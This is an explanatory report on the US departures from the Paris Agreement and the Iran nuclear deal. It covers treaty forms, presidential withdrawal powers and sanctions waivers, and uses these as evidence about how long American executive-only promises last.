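# US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as evidence about American promises

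## What can a US president promise alone, and who can undo it?

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change in December 2015. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, reached in July of that year, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China offered relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama brought the United States into both agreements without asking the Senate to approve them as treaties. In 2017 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and in 2018 he withdrew it from the Iran deal. President Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, and Trump later left it again.

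The Paris Agreement binds its parties under international law, but the Iran nuclear deal, on the usual reading, never did. Commentators still often cite the two together as evidence that an American promise lasts only while the president who made it is in office. Whether that is right matters to governments weighing a new American pledge, and China would be one of them if Washington offered it a pledge on artificial intelligence that rested on the president's word.

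### Four forms of promise

The main forms of promise differ in who has to agree to them. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) gives the rules behind this table. It is a guide for the Congressional Research Service, which does legal and policy research for Congress.

| Form | Who must agree | Binding in international law? | Effect on US law | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president, after two thirds of the senators present consent | Yes | Some terms rank with federal statutes at once; others need an act of Congress | In practice the president alone, though no court has settled the point |
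| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and ordinary majorities in both houses | Yes | Same rank as a federal statute | Depends on the statute behind it; presidents claim the power where the statute sets no limit |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Can override state law; usually yields to a federal statute | The president |
| Political commitment | The president | No | None | The president, at any time |

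The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created NATO, is an Article II treaty. The president ratifies such treaties, though people often say the Senate does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the Senate passes a resolution of consent, and the president may then ratify the treaty. The Senate can attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them.

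Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement after the president has signed it, as it did with the 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, or give permission in advance. The practice is old: in 1792 Congress authorised the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign post offices. Sole executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers, and the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War is an example. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 nations made promises about borders and human rights, were a political commitment. (There is also a class of executive agreements that rest on an earlier Senate-approved treaty.)

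Most of these distinctions apply only within the United States. International law gives a binding executive agreement the same status as a treaty, as The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, a 2026 draft from the American Law Institute's project to restate this body of law, states explicitly. For foreign governments, the legal distinction that matters is between the first three rows of the table and the last.

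Politically, it may matter more whether Congress ever voted on a promise. An executive-only pledge is any US promise, binding or not, that rests on the president's authority without a vote of Congress. Congress never voted on either pact, so both fit this definition, though Paris fits less neatly. The Obama administration called Paris an executive agreement but never published the exact source of its authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) lists existing statutes, the president's own powers and an earlier climate treaty approved by the Senate as possible sources.

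### Why so few promises go to the Senate

According to a widely cited count in the American Law Institute draft, the United States made 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first fifty years under the Constitution. Between 1939 and 1989, it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, so treaties made up less than 6 percent of the total. Mulligan gives an estimate that executive agreements now make up more than 90 percent.

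Those figures leave out non-binding promises. Congress began to require reports on significant ones only in September 2023. The State Department reported 311 agreements and non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, according to *International Commitments* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, says 88 of these, more than a quarter, were non-binding. The true number is certainly higher, because the law exempts instruments that rest on military or intelligence authorities. Three law professors reported that the Defense Department alone had identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when they sued for its records, according to Nixon (2026) in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*.

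The obvious reason for the shift is that 34 senators can stop a treaty when all 100 are present. Still, Bradley (2007) points out in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* that the Senate rarely votes a treaty down. More often, a president expects opposition and never submits the treaty, or submits it and the Senate leaves it pending. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 but did not send it to the Senate. The convention on discrimination against women, which the United States signed in 1980, twice cleared the Senate's foreign relations committee but never got a floor vote. The United States took about forty years to ratify the convention against genocide.

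The alternatives to a treaty carry little legal risk. No court has laid down which agreements must go to the Senate, and when opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) argued that it required Senate approval as a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to decide. The State Department lists eight factors for choosing a form, including past practice, the preference of Congress and the need for speed, but none works like a rule. By custom, presidents sent most human rights, extradition and arms control agreements to the Senate, although Just Security's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* argues that even this remaining use of treaties has lost its importance. A 1961 statute also generally bars the president from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments in a "militarily significant" way without a treaty or an act of Congress.

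Most executive agreements rest at least partly on a statute passed by Congress. One study in the American Law Institute draft found that 88.3 percent of those made between 1946 and 1972 did, while only 5.5 percent rested on executive authority alone. For non-binding political commitments, by contrast, the State Department relied only on the president's constitutional authority in every case whose legal basis it had published through July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). These commitments include the memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026 and a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI.

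### How presidents came to leave treaties alone

The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. Lawyers broadly agree that if a president had the authority to make a pledge alone, that president or a successor can also end it alone. They disagree about whether a president can do the same with a treaty the Senate approved.

The United States first ended treaties in 1798, when Congress passed a statute declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the country. Through the nineteenth century, Congress or the Senate authorised or instructed the president to give notice of withdrawal, or approved the notice afterwards. Around 1900, presidents began to withdraw from treaties without this approval. Franklin Roosevelt did so far more often, and it became the normal practice, mostly because Congress did not challenge it.

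The one serious clash was *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). As part of recognising the government in Beijing, President Jimmy Carter gave notice that the United States would end its 1954 mutual defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and two dozen other members of Congress sued, and the district court held that Carter needed the consent of the Senate or of both houses. The appeals court reversed. It relied heavily on the treaty's termination clause, which set no condition on how the United States was to decide to end it.

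Two weeks later the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's ruling and ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on why. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, which the president and Congress should settle between themselves. Justice Lewis Powell thought the suit was premature because the Senate had not voted against the termination. Only Justice William Brennan addressed whether Carter had the power to end the treaty, and he would have upheld it on the narrow ground that presidents choose which foreign governments to recognise. That reasoning would not obviously cover a climate treaty.

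So the Court never held that presidents may withdraw from treaties without Congress, but the case has had almost that effect in practice. Lower courts followed the four justices in dismissing a suit over President Ronald Reagan's termination of a treaty with Nicaragua and, in 2002, a suit by 32 members of the House over President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The executive branch then claimed broader power. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts, concluded that the president could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress, even though Congress had approved the agreement by statute. In 2020 the office concluded that treaty withdrawal is an exclusive presidential power, and that Congress therefore could not require 120 days' notice before the US left the Open Skies Treaty, an arms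 control agreement.

The latest case is the US withdrawal from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty from which Paris descends. The Senate consented to the Convention in 1992, and the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026, with effect a year later, according to the official notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Sue Biniaz and Jean Galbraith wrote in Just Security in January 2026 that, under the mainstream legal view, a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty when the exit is lawful internationally. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues the opposite, and would give Congress a part in leaving even Paris and the Iran deal. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, still treated the question as open in 2026, as well as whether a later president could rejoin such a treaty without going back to the Senate.

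The president's power to leave agreements still has two limits. Leaving an agreement does not repeal the statutes that Congress passed to carry it out, and only Congress can repeal them. Congress can also try to forbid an exit in advance, as it has with NATO. No court has ruled on a president who defied such a law, and it is far from clear that anyone could sue.

### Exit, breach and non-performance

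Lawfully withdrawing from an agreement is different from breaking it, although critics of the American record tend to say that the United States "broke" its agreements. Most modern treaties contain a clause that lets a party leave on notice, and a government that follows the clause has kept to the bargain, since the other parties accepted the clause when they joined. Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a party cannot give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and its withdrawal takes effect at least a year after notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the notice for the second American exit from Paris, records notification on 27 January 2025 and departure on 27 January 2026.

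A state commits a breach when it violates a duty that still binds it. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that an attempt to leave a treaty without meeting its conditions for withdrawal has no effect, so a state that then stops performing remains a party and may be in breach. If a treaty has no exit clause, the default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice.

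The least clear case is non-performance, in which a government remains a party to a treaty but stops paying, attending or carrying out the policies that others expected of it. This is a breach if the treaty required those things, but legal if it only encouraged them. Biniaz and Galbraith note that Trump's January 2026 memorandum on leaving UN bodies defined "withdrawal" as ceasing to take part in them or fund them. A government can do that immediately, but the United States remains a party to the climate convention until February 2027.

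Legal terms mostly don't apply to a political commitment. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) records that the Obama and Trump administrations both treated the JCPOA as non-binding. If they were right, the United States could abandon it in a day without legally breaching it, though some lawyers have argued that a UN Security Council resolution made parts of it legally binding.

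A partner that has already delivered its side of a bargain needs to know how long the other side's promise will last. Commitment volatility is a state's tendency to drop its promises and take them up again as its government changes. Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, writes in Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal in the Context of the President's Astonishing Foreign Affairs Powers* (2026) that policies a president makes alone "tend to seesaw across presidencies." Paris fits this pattern better than the Iran deal, which Biden tried and failed to restore.

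The discount is how much less a partner values a promise because it may not be kept. Suppose a government values a ten-year promise at 100, with each year worth the same. If it expects the promise to lapse after four years, the promise is worth 40 and the discount is 60. If it also expects a later president to resume the promise for three of the remaining years, the discount falls to 30. Real partners don't have such exact numbers, and an interruption can do damage that resuming the promise does not repair.

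### Timeline

The dates come from the Congressional Research Service, Executive Functions and the United Nations.

- **July 2015:** Iran and six powers conclude the JCPOA.
- **12 December 2015:** Governments adopt the Paris Agreement.
- **16 January 2016:** Most of the JCPOA's sanctions relief begins.
- **3 September 2016:** The United States formally accepts Paris, which enters into force on 4 November.
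- **1 June 2017:** Trump announces withdrawal from Paris.
- **May 2018:** Trump takes the United States out of the JCPOA.
- **4 November 2020:** The first withdrawal from Paris takes effect.
- **2021:** Biden rejoins Paris.
- **27 January 2025:** The United States gives notice of a second withdrawal from Paris, effective 27 January 2026.

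## Why did the US join the Paris Agreement without the Senate, and how did it leave twice?

Obama kept the Paris Agreement away from the Senate because it would almost certainly have failed there. Approval required a two-thirds vote, and Republicans, most of whom opposed the agreement, held 54 of the 100 seats. Other governments knew this. In June 2015 Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who would chair the Paris conference, told African delegates that they had to find a formula that avoided Congress, because "if it comes to the Congress, they will refuse." Groves (2016), a fellow of the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted the remark in *Paris Climate Promise*, testimony to a House committee, as a sign that the administration meant to bypass the Senate.

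The negotiators needed an agreement that a president could accept alone, so they had to work around two positions the Senate had taken in the 1990s.

### The Senate's conditions

President George H. W. Bush sent the UN climate convention to the Senate in September 1992. The convention committed rich countries to adopt policies to limit greenhouse gases but set no binding target or deadline. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked whether the Senate would vote on a later agreement with "targets and timetables", and the administration answered that it would expect to submit one. The committee wrote in its report that a decision by the convention's members "to adopt targets and timetables would have to be submitted to the Senate."

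The committee's sentence does not distinguish between binding and non-binding targets, but at least one senator who had pressed for the language was thinking of binding ones. In the floor debate of 7 October 1992, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), Mitch McConnell of Kentucky said he had feared that a president might reinterpret the convention as a "binding commitment to targets and timetables" without asking the Senate. He said the committee had added language to its report to rule this out.

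The second position came in July 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate a new climate agreement in Kyoto. Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997). It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that required rich countries to limit emissions without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It covered agreements reached in Kyoto "or thereafter" and named China first among its examples of developing countries. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting. The resolution only expressed the Senate's opinion, but far more senators voted for it than are needed to block a treaty.

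The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 failed the first condition because it set binding targets for 37 high-income countries and the European Union but none for developing countries. President Bill Clinton's administration signed it but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*, would not submit it to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments. The administration never submitted it, and there was no Senate vote on the protocol, though people often say the Senate rejected it. The protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States.

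### Binding procedures, non-binding targets

Many European governments wanted the Paris Agreement to include legally binding emissions targets. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expected the Obama administration to refuse because of the assurance Bush's officials had given the Senate in 1992. In October 2015 the State Department wrote to Senator Bob Corker, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking binding targets for anyone.

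The negotiators settled on binding procedures but non-binding results. Each party must publish a climate target that it sets for itself, called a nationally determined contribution, but does not have to meet it. The table follows the official text, the *Paris Agreement* of the UNFCCC (the UN climate convention).

| Subject | Key words | Does it bind each party? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a national target (Article 4.2) | "shall" | Yes |
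| Taking domestic measures aimed at the target (Article 4.2) | "shall pursue" | Yes, but only to try |
| Meeting the target (Article 4.2) | "intends to achieve" | No |
| Economy-wide cuts by rich countries (Article 4.4) | "should" | No |
| A new target every five years (Article 4.9) | "shall" | Yes |
| Reporting emissions and progress (Article 13.7) | "shall" | Yes |
| Money for developing countries (Article 9) | "shall" | Rich countries only, with no amount set for any of them |

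Article 15 creates a committee to promote compliance, but the committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive." The main pressure on a country that misses its target is therefore publicity, which the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* calls "name-and-shame."

This design also dealt with much of the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The agreement required no particular cut from the United States, so the resolution's condition about matching cuts from China did not apply, and both countries had to publish targets and report on them. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents, says in the subtitle of *Declassified Record Begins to Detail U.S. Negotiating Strategy in Paris Agreement* (2025) that Secretary of State John Kerry sought to hold other nations legally accountable without constraining American options. He got less than that, since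 the accountability in the final text is mostly procedural and applies to the United States too.

### "Shall" becomes "should"

This arrangement nearly broke down over one word on 12 December 2015, the last day of the conference. The French hosts had circulated a draft they presented as final. Article 4.4 stated that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets." The next sentence, about developing countries, used "should."

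According to Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, the American delegation could not accept "shall" because it would have made the cuts a legal obligation. The delegates apparently believed that the president could take on such an obligation only with the approval of two thirds of the Senate or majorities in both houses. "Should" made the cuts a goal, which the president could agree to alone. Kerry told reporters afterwards, "We cannot do this and we will not do this." According to Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the ‘shall’ crisis*, a report from the conference hall, the Americans also thought the original wording would restore the strict division between rich and poor countries that they had fought to remove.

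The French warned that reopening the text could make the deal collapse, because other countries wanted changes too. Kerry went to see several ministers, including Xie Zhenhua, China's lead negotiator. Friedman describes a final huddle near the stage between Kerry and Xie, with Fabius and the chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, beside them. Then Fabius had a clerk read out a list of typographical corrections, including the change from "shall" to "should", and at 7:26 p.m. he declared the agreement adopted.

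The Americans said the word was a clerical error, and Stern said it had not appeared in any earlier draft. Several delegates from developing countries didn't believe this, or didn't care. Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement* quoted the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of Congo as saying "nobody's buying that." Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, who spoke for a group that included India, told Friedman that "shall" had been the group's "super red line." Even if the word was an honest mistake, every government in the hall had watched the conference change its text to suit American constitutional law.

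Nobody knows whether "shall" would have made anyone cut emissions faster. Lederman quotes the climate lawyer Daniel Bodansky, who wrote that two decades of research had not settled whether legally binding terms improve compliance.

### Did the Senate have to consent?

The administration argued that the emissions targets needed no one's consent because they were not binding, and that the binding parts, such as reporting, added little to the climate convention the Senate had approved in 1992. According to Congressional Research Service (2021), the State Department's view was that Paris contained no substantive legal obligations for the United States beyond those in the convention. The Center for American Progress (2015), a liberal think tank, also pointed to the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs and argued that the agreement would be consistent with existing US laws.

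Wirth (2015), in a law review article written before the conference, went further and argued that even binding emissions cuts would not necessarily need Senate approval or a new statute, because the existing legal authority Obama was already using for his climate plan might be enough. If so, Kerry didn't strictly need to remove "shall", but relying on this argument would have meant going back on what the administration had told Congress and risking a much harder legal fight.

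Groves, by contrast, concluded from the State Department's eight factors for choosing an agreement's form that Paris should be a treaty. The agreement would affect the whole country and had no end date. Obama planned to carry it out partly through the Clean Power Plan, a regulation that would require states to reduce emissions from power plants. Congress would have to provide the money for developing countries. Earlier presidents had sent major environmental agreements to the Senate, including those on endangered species and the ozone layer. A resolution asking for a Senate vote on Paris had 33 Senate and 74 House co-sponsors.

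Part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because Groves told the committee that the United States was "obligated to undertake" economy-wide targets, a duty Kerry had just removed. But the administration could not easily answer the argument from past practice, and the 1992 assurance was awkward for it. Groves argued that the Senate had consented to the convention relying on a promise about all targets and timetables, with no exception for non-binding ones. A plausible reply is that each country wrote its own target, so the Paris conference did not adopt one for any country, and that McConnell's complaint in 1992 was about binding commitments. Still, Groves has a fair point if the committee's words are read literally.

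No court settled whether the agreement needed the Senate's approval. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and members introduced several resolutions calling for a Senate vote, but according to the Congressional Research Service none went any further. Groves also argued that without a vote in Congress, the agreement "lacks sustainable democratic legitimacy," a political point that has held up better than most of his legal ones.

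### China and the United States join together

Obama signed the American instrument of acceptance on 29 August 2016. On 3 September, before a G20 summit in Hangzhou, China, he handed it to the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and President Xi Jinping handed over China's at the same event. The two presidents had planned this for months, announcing in March that both countries would try to join that year. In remarks that appear in the World Times' *White House defends Obama evading Senate on Paris climate deal*, the White House adviser Brian Deese pointed to that announcement and defended Obama's right to join by executive agreement.

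The joint step helped the agreement take effect quickly. Under Article 21, it would enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions had joined. China and the United States together produced about 38 percent. Enough other governments joined within weeks for the agreement to enter into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Americans elected Trump.

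China was more than just one of nearly 200 parties to this American promise, because Xi had timed China's acceptance at Hangzhou to match Obama's. China's government must have known that the American pledge rested on Obama's authority alone, since Xie had been in the huddle over "shall" and the White House had openly defended its plan to bypass the Senate. Neither country made its acceptance legally conditional on the other's, so the American exits did not release China from any obligation.

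### Article 28 and the first exit

Article 28 barred the United States from giving notice of withdrawal for three years from 4 November 2016. Withdrawal could take effect no sooner than a year after notice, so the earliest possible exit date was 4 November 2020, the day after the 2020 presidential election.

Trump announced the withdrawal at the White House on 1 June 2017, arguing mainly that the agreement was unfair. He said China could increase its emissions for another 13 years and India could double its coal production, while emissions cuts would hurt American workers. Citing a study by the consulting firm National Economic Research Associates (NERA), he said the agreement could eliminate up to 2.7 million jobs by 2025. He also said that full compliance by every country would lower the global temperature in 2100 by only 0.2 degrees Celsius. He objected to the cost of the Green Climate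 Fund, which helps developing countries, and warned that membership could expose the United States to lawsuits and hinder efforts to loosen energy rules. He offered to rejoin on better terms.

The economic figures are weakly supported. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, rated the claim about lost jobs and production as based on a flawed study, and one expert it consulted objected to picking that model's results without comparing them with others. PolitiFact also noted that the agreement does not allow or forbid specific actions such as building coal plants. The complaint about China is better founded. China's target did let its emissions rise until about 2030, and 95 senators had objected to unequal terms twenty years earlier. But the United States had also chosen its own target, and Trump called the agreement "non-binding" in the same speech. His point about energy rules is probably the strongest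 reason to leave such an agreement instead of ignoring it. If it stayed in, a government that wanted to undo its climate policies would have had to keep publishing new targets and reporting its failure to meet the old ones.

The United States stopped carrying out its commitments long before it left. Trump declared in the speech that it would cease "all implementation" that day. This covered Obama's target of cutting emissions to 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025, and further payments to the Green Climate Fund, to which Obama had pledged $3 billion and paid $1 billion. In 2019 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the Clean Power Plan, which the Supreme Court had put on hold three years earlier.

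For almost three and a half years, the United States was a party to an agreement whose main purpose it had publicly abandoned. The negotiators had deliberately written the agreement so that missing the target would not violate it. This allowed Obama to join without the Senate, but it also allowed Trump to drop the target immediately, without waiting for the formal exit under Article 28.

The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 4 November 2019, the first day it could, and the United States left a year later. Biden signed a new instrument of acceptance on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, again without a Senate vote. It took effect thirty days later, on 19 February, after the country had been out for 107 days.

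In April 2021 Biden announced a new target of cutting emissions to 50 to 52 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. This time Congress helped by passing the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which put nearly $369 billion into clean energy and other climate measures. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program cites a projection that the act would reduce emissions by about 40 percent by 2030, more than the 30 percent expected under existing policy but still short of Biden's target.

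### The second exit

Trump ordered the second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) gives the dates for both exits, except the end of the three-year bar, which follows from Article 28.

| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in force for the US | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
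| Three-year bar on notice ends | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| President announces or orders exit | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| US gives notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time from announcement to exit | 3 years and 5 months | 1 year and 1 week |

The second exit was faster because the three-year bar on withdrawal had already run out. Obama joined near the end of his presidency, so most of the bar fell in Trump's first term. Biden joined at the start of his, and the bar expired eleven months before he left office. If a future president rejoins on the first day of a four-year term, the bar will again expire before a successor takes office. A president would have to wait until after the first year of the term to rejoin in order to bind a successor beyond the one-year notice period.

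Even the first exit could have been quicker. Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a country that leaves the climate convention also leaves the agreement, and the convention requires only a year's notice. Trump did not use that route in 2017, but in 2026 he decided to leave the convention too.

In the 2025 order, published by the White House as *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements*, Trump gave reasons similar to those of 2017, but more briefly. He wrote that recent climate agreements did not reflect American values or the country's contributions, and that they sent taxpayers' money to countries that "do not require, or merit, financial assistance." He also argued that the United States had grown its economy while reducing pollution and greenhouse gas emissions, and that its record should be a model for others.

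Trump's order also declared that the United States would treat its withdrawal, and the end of any obligations, as effective as soon as it gave notice. Article 28 doesn't allow this, and the UN recorded the exit as taking effect a year later. Knox, Bodansky and Rajamani (2025), in *The Trump Administration Steps Back from International Environmental Cooperation*, point out that the United States would have violated the agreement by failing to meet an obligation during that year. They thought this unlikely, because only two procedural duties fell due before the exit, submitting a new national target and a progress report, and Biden's administration had already done both. Around August 2025, however, the United States had still not filed that year's emissions inventory, a separate duty under the climate convention.

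American policy again changed well before the legal exit, and this time it changed more. During 2025, according to Knox and colleagues, the administration:

- closed the State Department's climate negotiations office and abolished the post of climate envoy;
- rescinded $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund;
- dismissed the scientists who were writing a climate report that Congress requires;
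- proposed to withdraw the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which is the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act;
- threatened to retaliate against countries that backed a charge on emissions from shipping.

The administration also cancelled billions of dollars in clean energy awards and halted work on all major offshore wind projects, as ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)* (2026) reports. In July 2025 Congress cut back many of the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. Trump could not have repealed the credits by himself, so Biden's policy lasted until Republicans controlled both houses of Congress as well as the presidency.

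In November 2026 the United States was still outside the Paris Agreement, along with Iran, Libya and Yemen. It sent no official delegation to that month's UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. Democratic politicians, encouraged by their party's victories in the congressional elections, went anyway and promised that the country would return "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Members of Congress cannot rejoin on the country's behalf, and the next presidential term begins in January 2029. By then the country will probably have to rejoin the UN climate convention first, because only parties to the convention can join Paris and the American exit from it takes effect in February 2027.

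## Why was the Iran deal never a binding agreement, and how did the US leave it?

Trump left the Iran deal with one announcement on 8 May 2018, whereas he had to wait at least a year for each of his exits from the Paris Agreement to take effect. The Iran deal did not legally require the United States to stay, and the American side consisted mostly of temporary sanctions waivers that he could stop renewing.

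### What Iran gave up

Nuclear power plants typically run on uranium containing less than 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, while bombs need about 90 percent. Centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Iran had 19,000 of them before the deal, by Secretary of State John Kerry's count, and US officials estimated that it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The deal was meant to lengthen that time to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit* (Kerr and Katzman, 2018), a guide for Congress, sets out the main limits.

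| Subject | Limit on Iran | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms | 15 years |
| Place of enrichment | The Natanz site only | 15 years |
| Fordow, a second enrichment site | No nuclear material | 15 years |
| Centrifuge parts | Open to inspectors | 20 years |
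| Uranium mills | Open to inspectors | 25 years |
| Work on designing a bomb | Banned | No end date |

Iran also agreed to disable the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak and rebuild the reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could visit the Natanz buildings daily and could ask to see undeclared sites. If Iran objected, a commission of the deal's parties could decide the matter by majority vote, and the whole procedure could take no more than 24 days.

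Iran had to carry out the first steps before it got most of the sanctions relief. It shipped enriched uranium to Russia on 28 December 2015, and the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted most of their nuclear sanctions on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed those steps.

### What the United States gave in return

The American sanctions that hurt Iran most could cut foreign banks and companies off from the US market for doing business with Iran. Congress had written many of these sanctions into law, and only Congress could repeal those laws.

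Obama eased sanctions through waivers, which are time-limited presidential decisions not to apply a sanction that remains in US law. He also revoked executive orders, took Iranian companies and individuals off a blacklist and licensed some trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2018). A later president could reverse all of these steps without Congress.

Presidents had to keep renewing the sanctions waivers. Katzman, Kerr and Heitshusen (2018), in *U.S. Decision to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement*, list four laws that Obama had to waive. The waiver for one of them, which targeted dealings with Iran's central bank, lasted only 120 days, and the others lasted about six months. Under the deal, the administration had until October 2023 to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions, and Congress could refuse. By then, presidents would have had to waive the central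 bank law about two dozen times in a row, over three presidential terms.

This made the US promise easier to reverse than Iran's. To restore its old programme, Iran had to reinstall centrifuges and build up a new stockpile, probably while inspectors watched. The United States could restore its sanctions by letting a waiver deadline pass. Flynt Leverett and Hillary Mann Leverett, two American critics of US policy towards Iran, recalled in *美国伊朗政策的特朗普转弯* (2018), an article for a Chinese journal, that they had warned of this before the deal was finished. They had said in early 2015 that Obama would only be committing himself to waive sanctions every six months while he was in office.

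Some lawyers doubted that Obama could use the waivers this way. Samuel Estreicher and Steven Menashi argued that Congress had meant them for individual cases, and that Obama was using them to overturn a whole system of sanctions. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser under Obama, replied that Congress had given the president exactly this power. In *Elements of Its Own Demise*, Jaffer (2019) agreed with the critics about what Congress intended. But although he was critical of the deal himself, he found nothing in the wording of the laws to stop a president from renewing the waivers for years.

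### Why nobody signed it

Representative Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, asked the State Department why the text of the Iran deal it had sent to Congress had no signatures. The department replied on 19 November 2015 that the deal was "not a signed document" and was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, but a set of political commitments. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) quotes the letter at length. The department wrote that the deal's success would depend on inspections and on Iran's knowing that the United States could restore its sanctions, but it offered nothing equivalent that would keep the United States to the deal.

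At a House hearing on 28 July 2015, Representative Reid Ribble asked Kerry why the deal was not a treaty. Kerry answered, "you can't pass a treaty anymore." A few minutes later, another member asked whether that was really the reason, and Kerry said there were "a lot of other reasons." He said the United States had no diplomatic relations with Iran and the talks involved six other countries. Both answers are in the transcript published by the House.

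The first answer is more convincing. Two countries can join the same treaty without diplomatic relations, as the United States and Iran have with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Senate would not have approved the Iran deal as a treaty, but Kerry exaggerated how hard it was to get any treaty approved. Jaffer counts 13 that the Senate approved between 2009 and 2014, including New START, a disputed nuclear arms treaty with Russia.

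The JCPOA's form was unusual for a nuclear agreement. David Jonas and Dyllan Taxman, whose study Jaffer cites, listed the 57 most significant arms control and non-proliferation agreements the United States had joined. Of these, 54 were legally binding, including 45 Article II treaties. The JCPOA was the only one of the 57 without signatures.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the deal was non-binding, as the State Department claimed. Koh pointed out that the parties called their measures voluntary and wrote that they "will" do things, avoiding "shall", the word that nearly caused the Paris conference to fail that December. Michael Ramsey, a law professor, thought the detailed schedule for sanctions relief looked more like a binding commitment. He was also unsure whether the American negotiators had made the deal's status clear to the other parties, since some Iranian officials had spoken as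 if it were binding. Jaffer sided with Ramsey, but a detailed schedule does not by itself make a promise legally binding.

Several American states had their own sanctions on Iran. A treaty might have overridden them, but Kerry agreed at the hearing that the deal would not. He said the administration would only urge those states not to interfere.

### The senators' letter and the vote in Congress

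On 9 March 2015, four months before negotiators finished the deal, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke any deal Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". They added that future Congresses could change its terms.

Many foreign policy commentators condemned the letter as interference in the talks, but its main legal point, that a later president could drop the deal, was right. The law professors Bruce Ackerman and David Golove still disputed this in the autumn of 2015. Opinio Juris' *State Department Confirms that Senators Rubio and Cotton were Right* (2015) treated the department's reply to Pompeo as settling the question in the senators' favor. The letter was also a fairly good guide to how the Senate would have voted on a treaty, since its 47 signatures were 13 more than opponents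 would have needed to block one.

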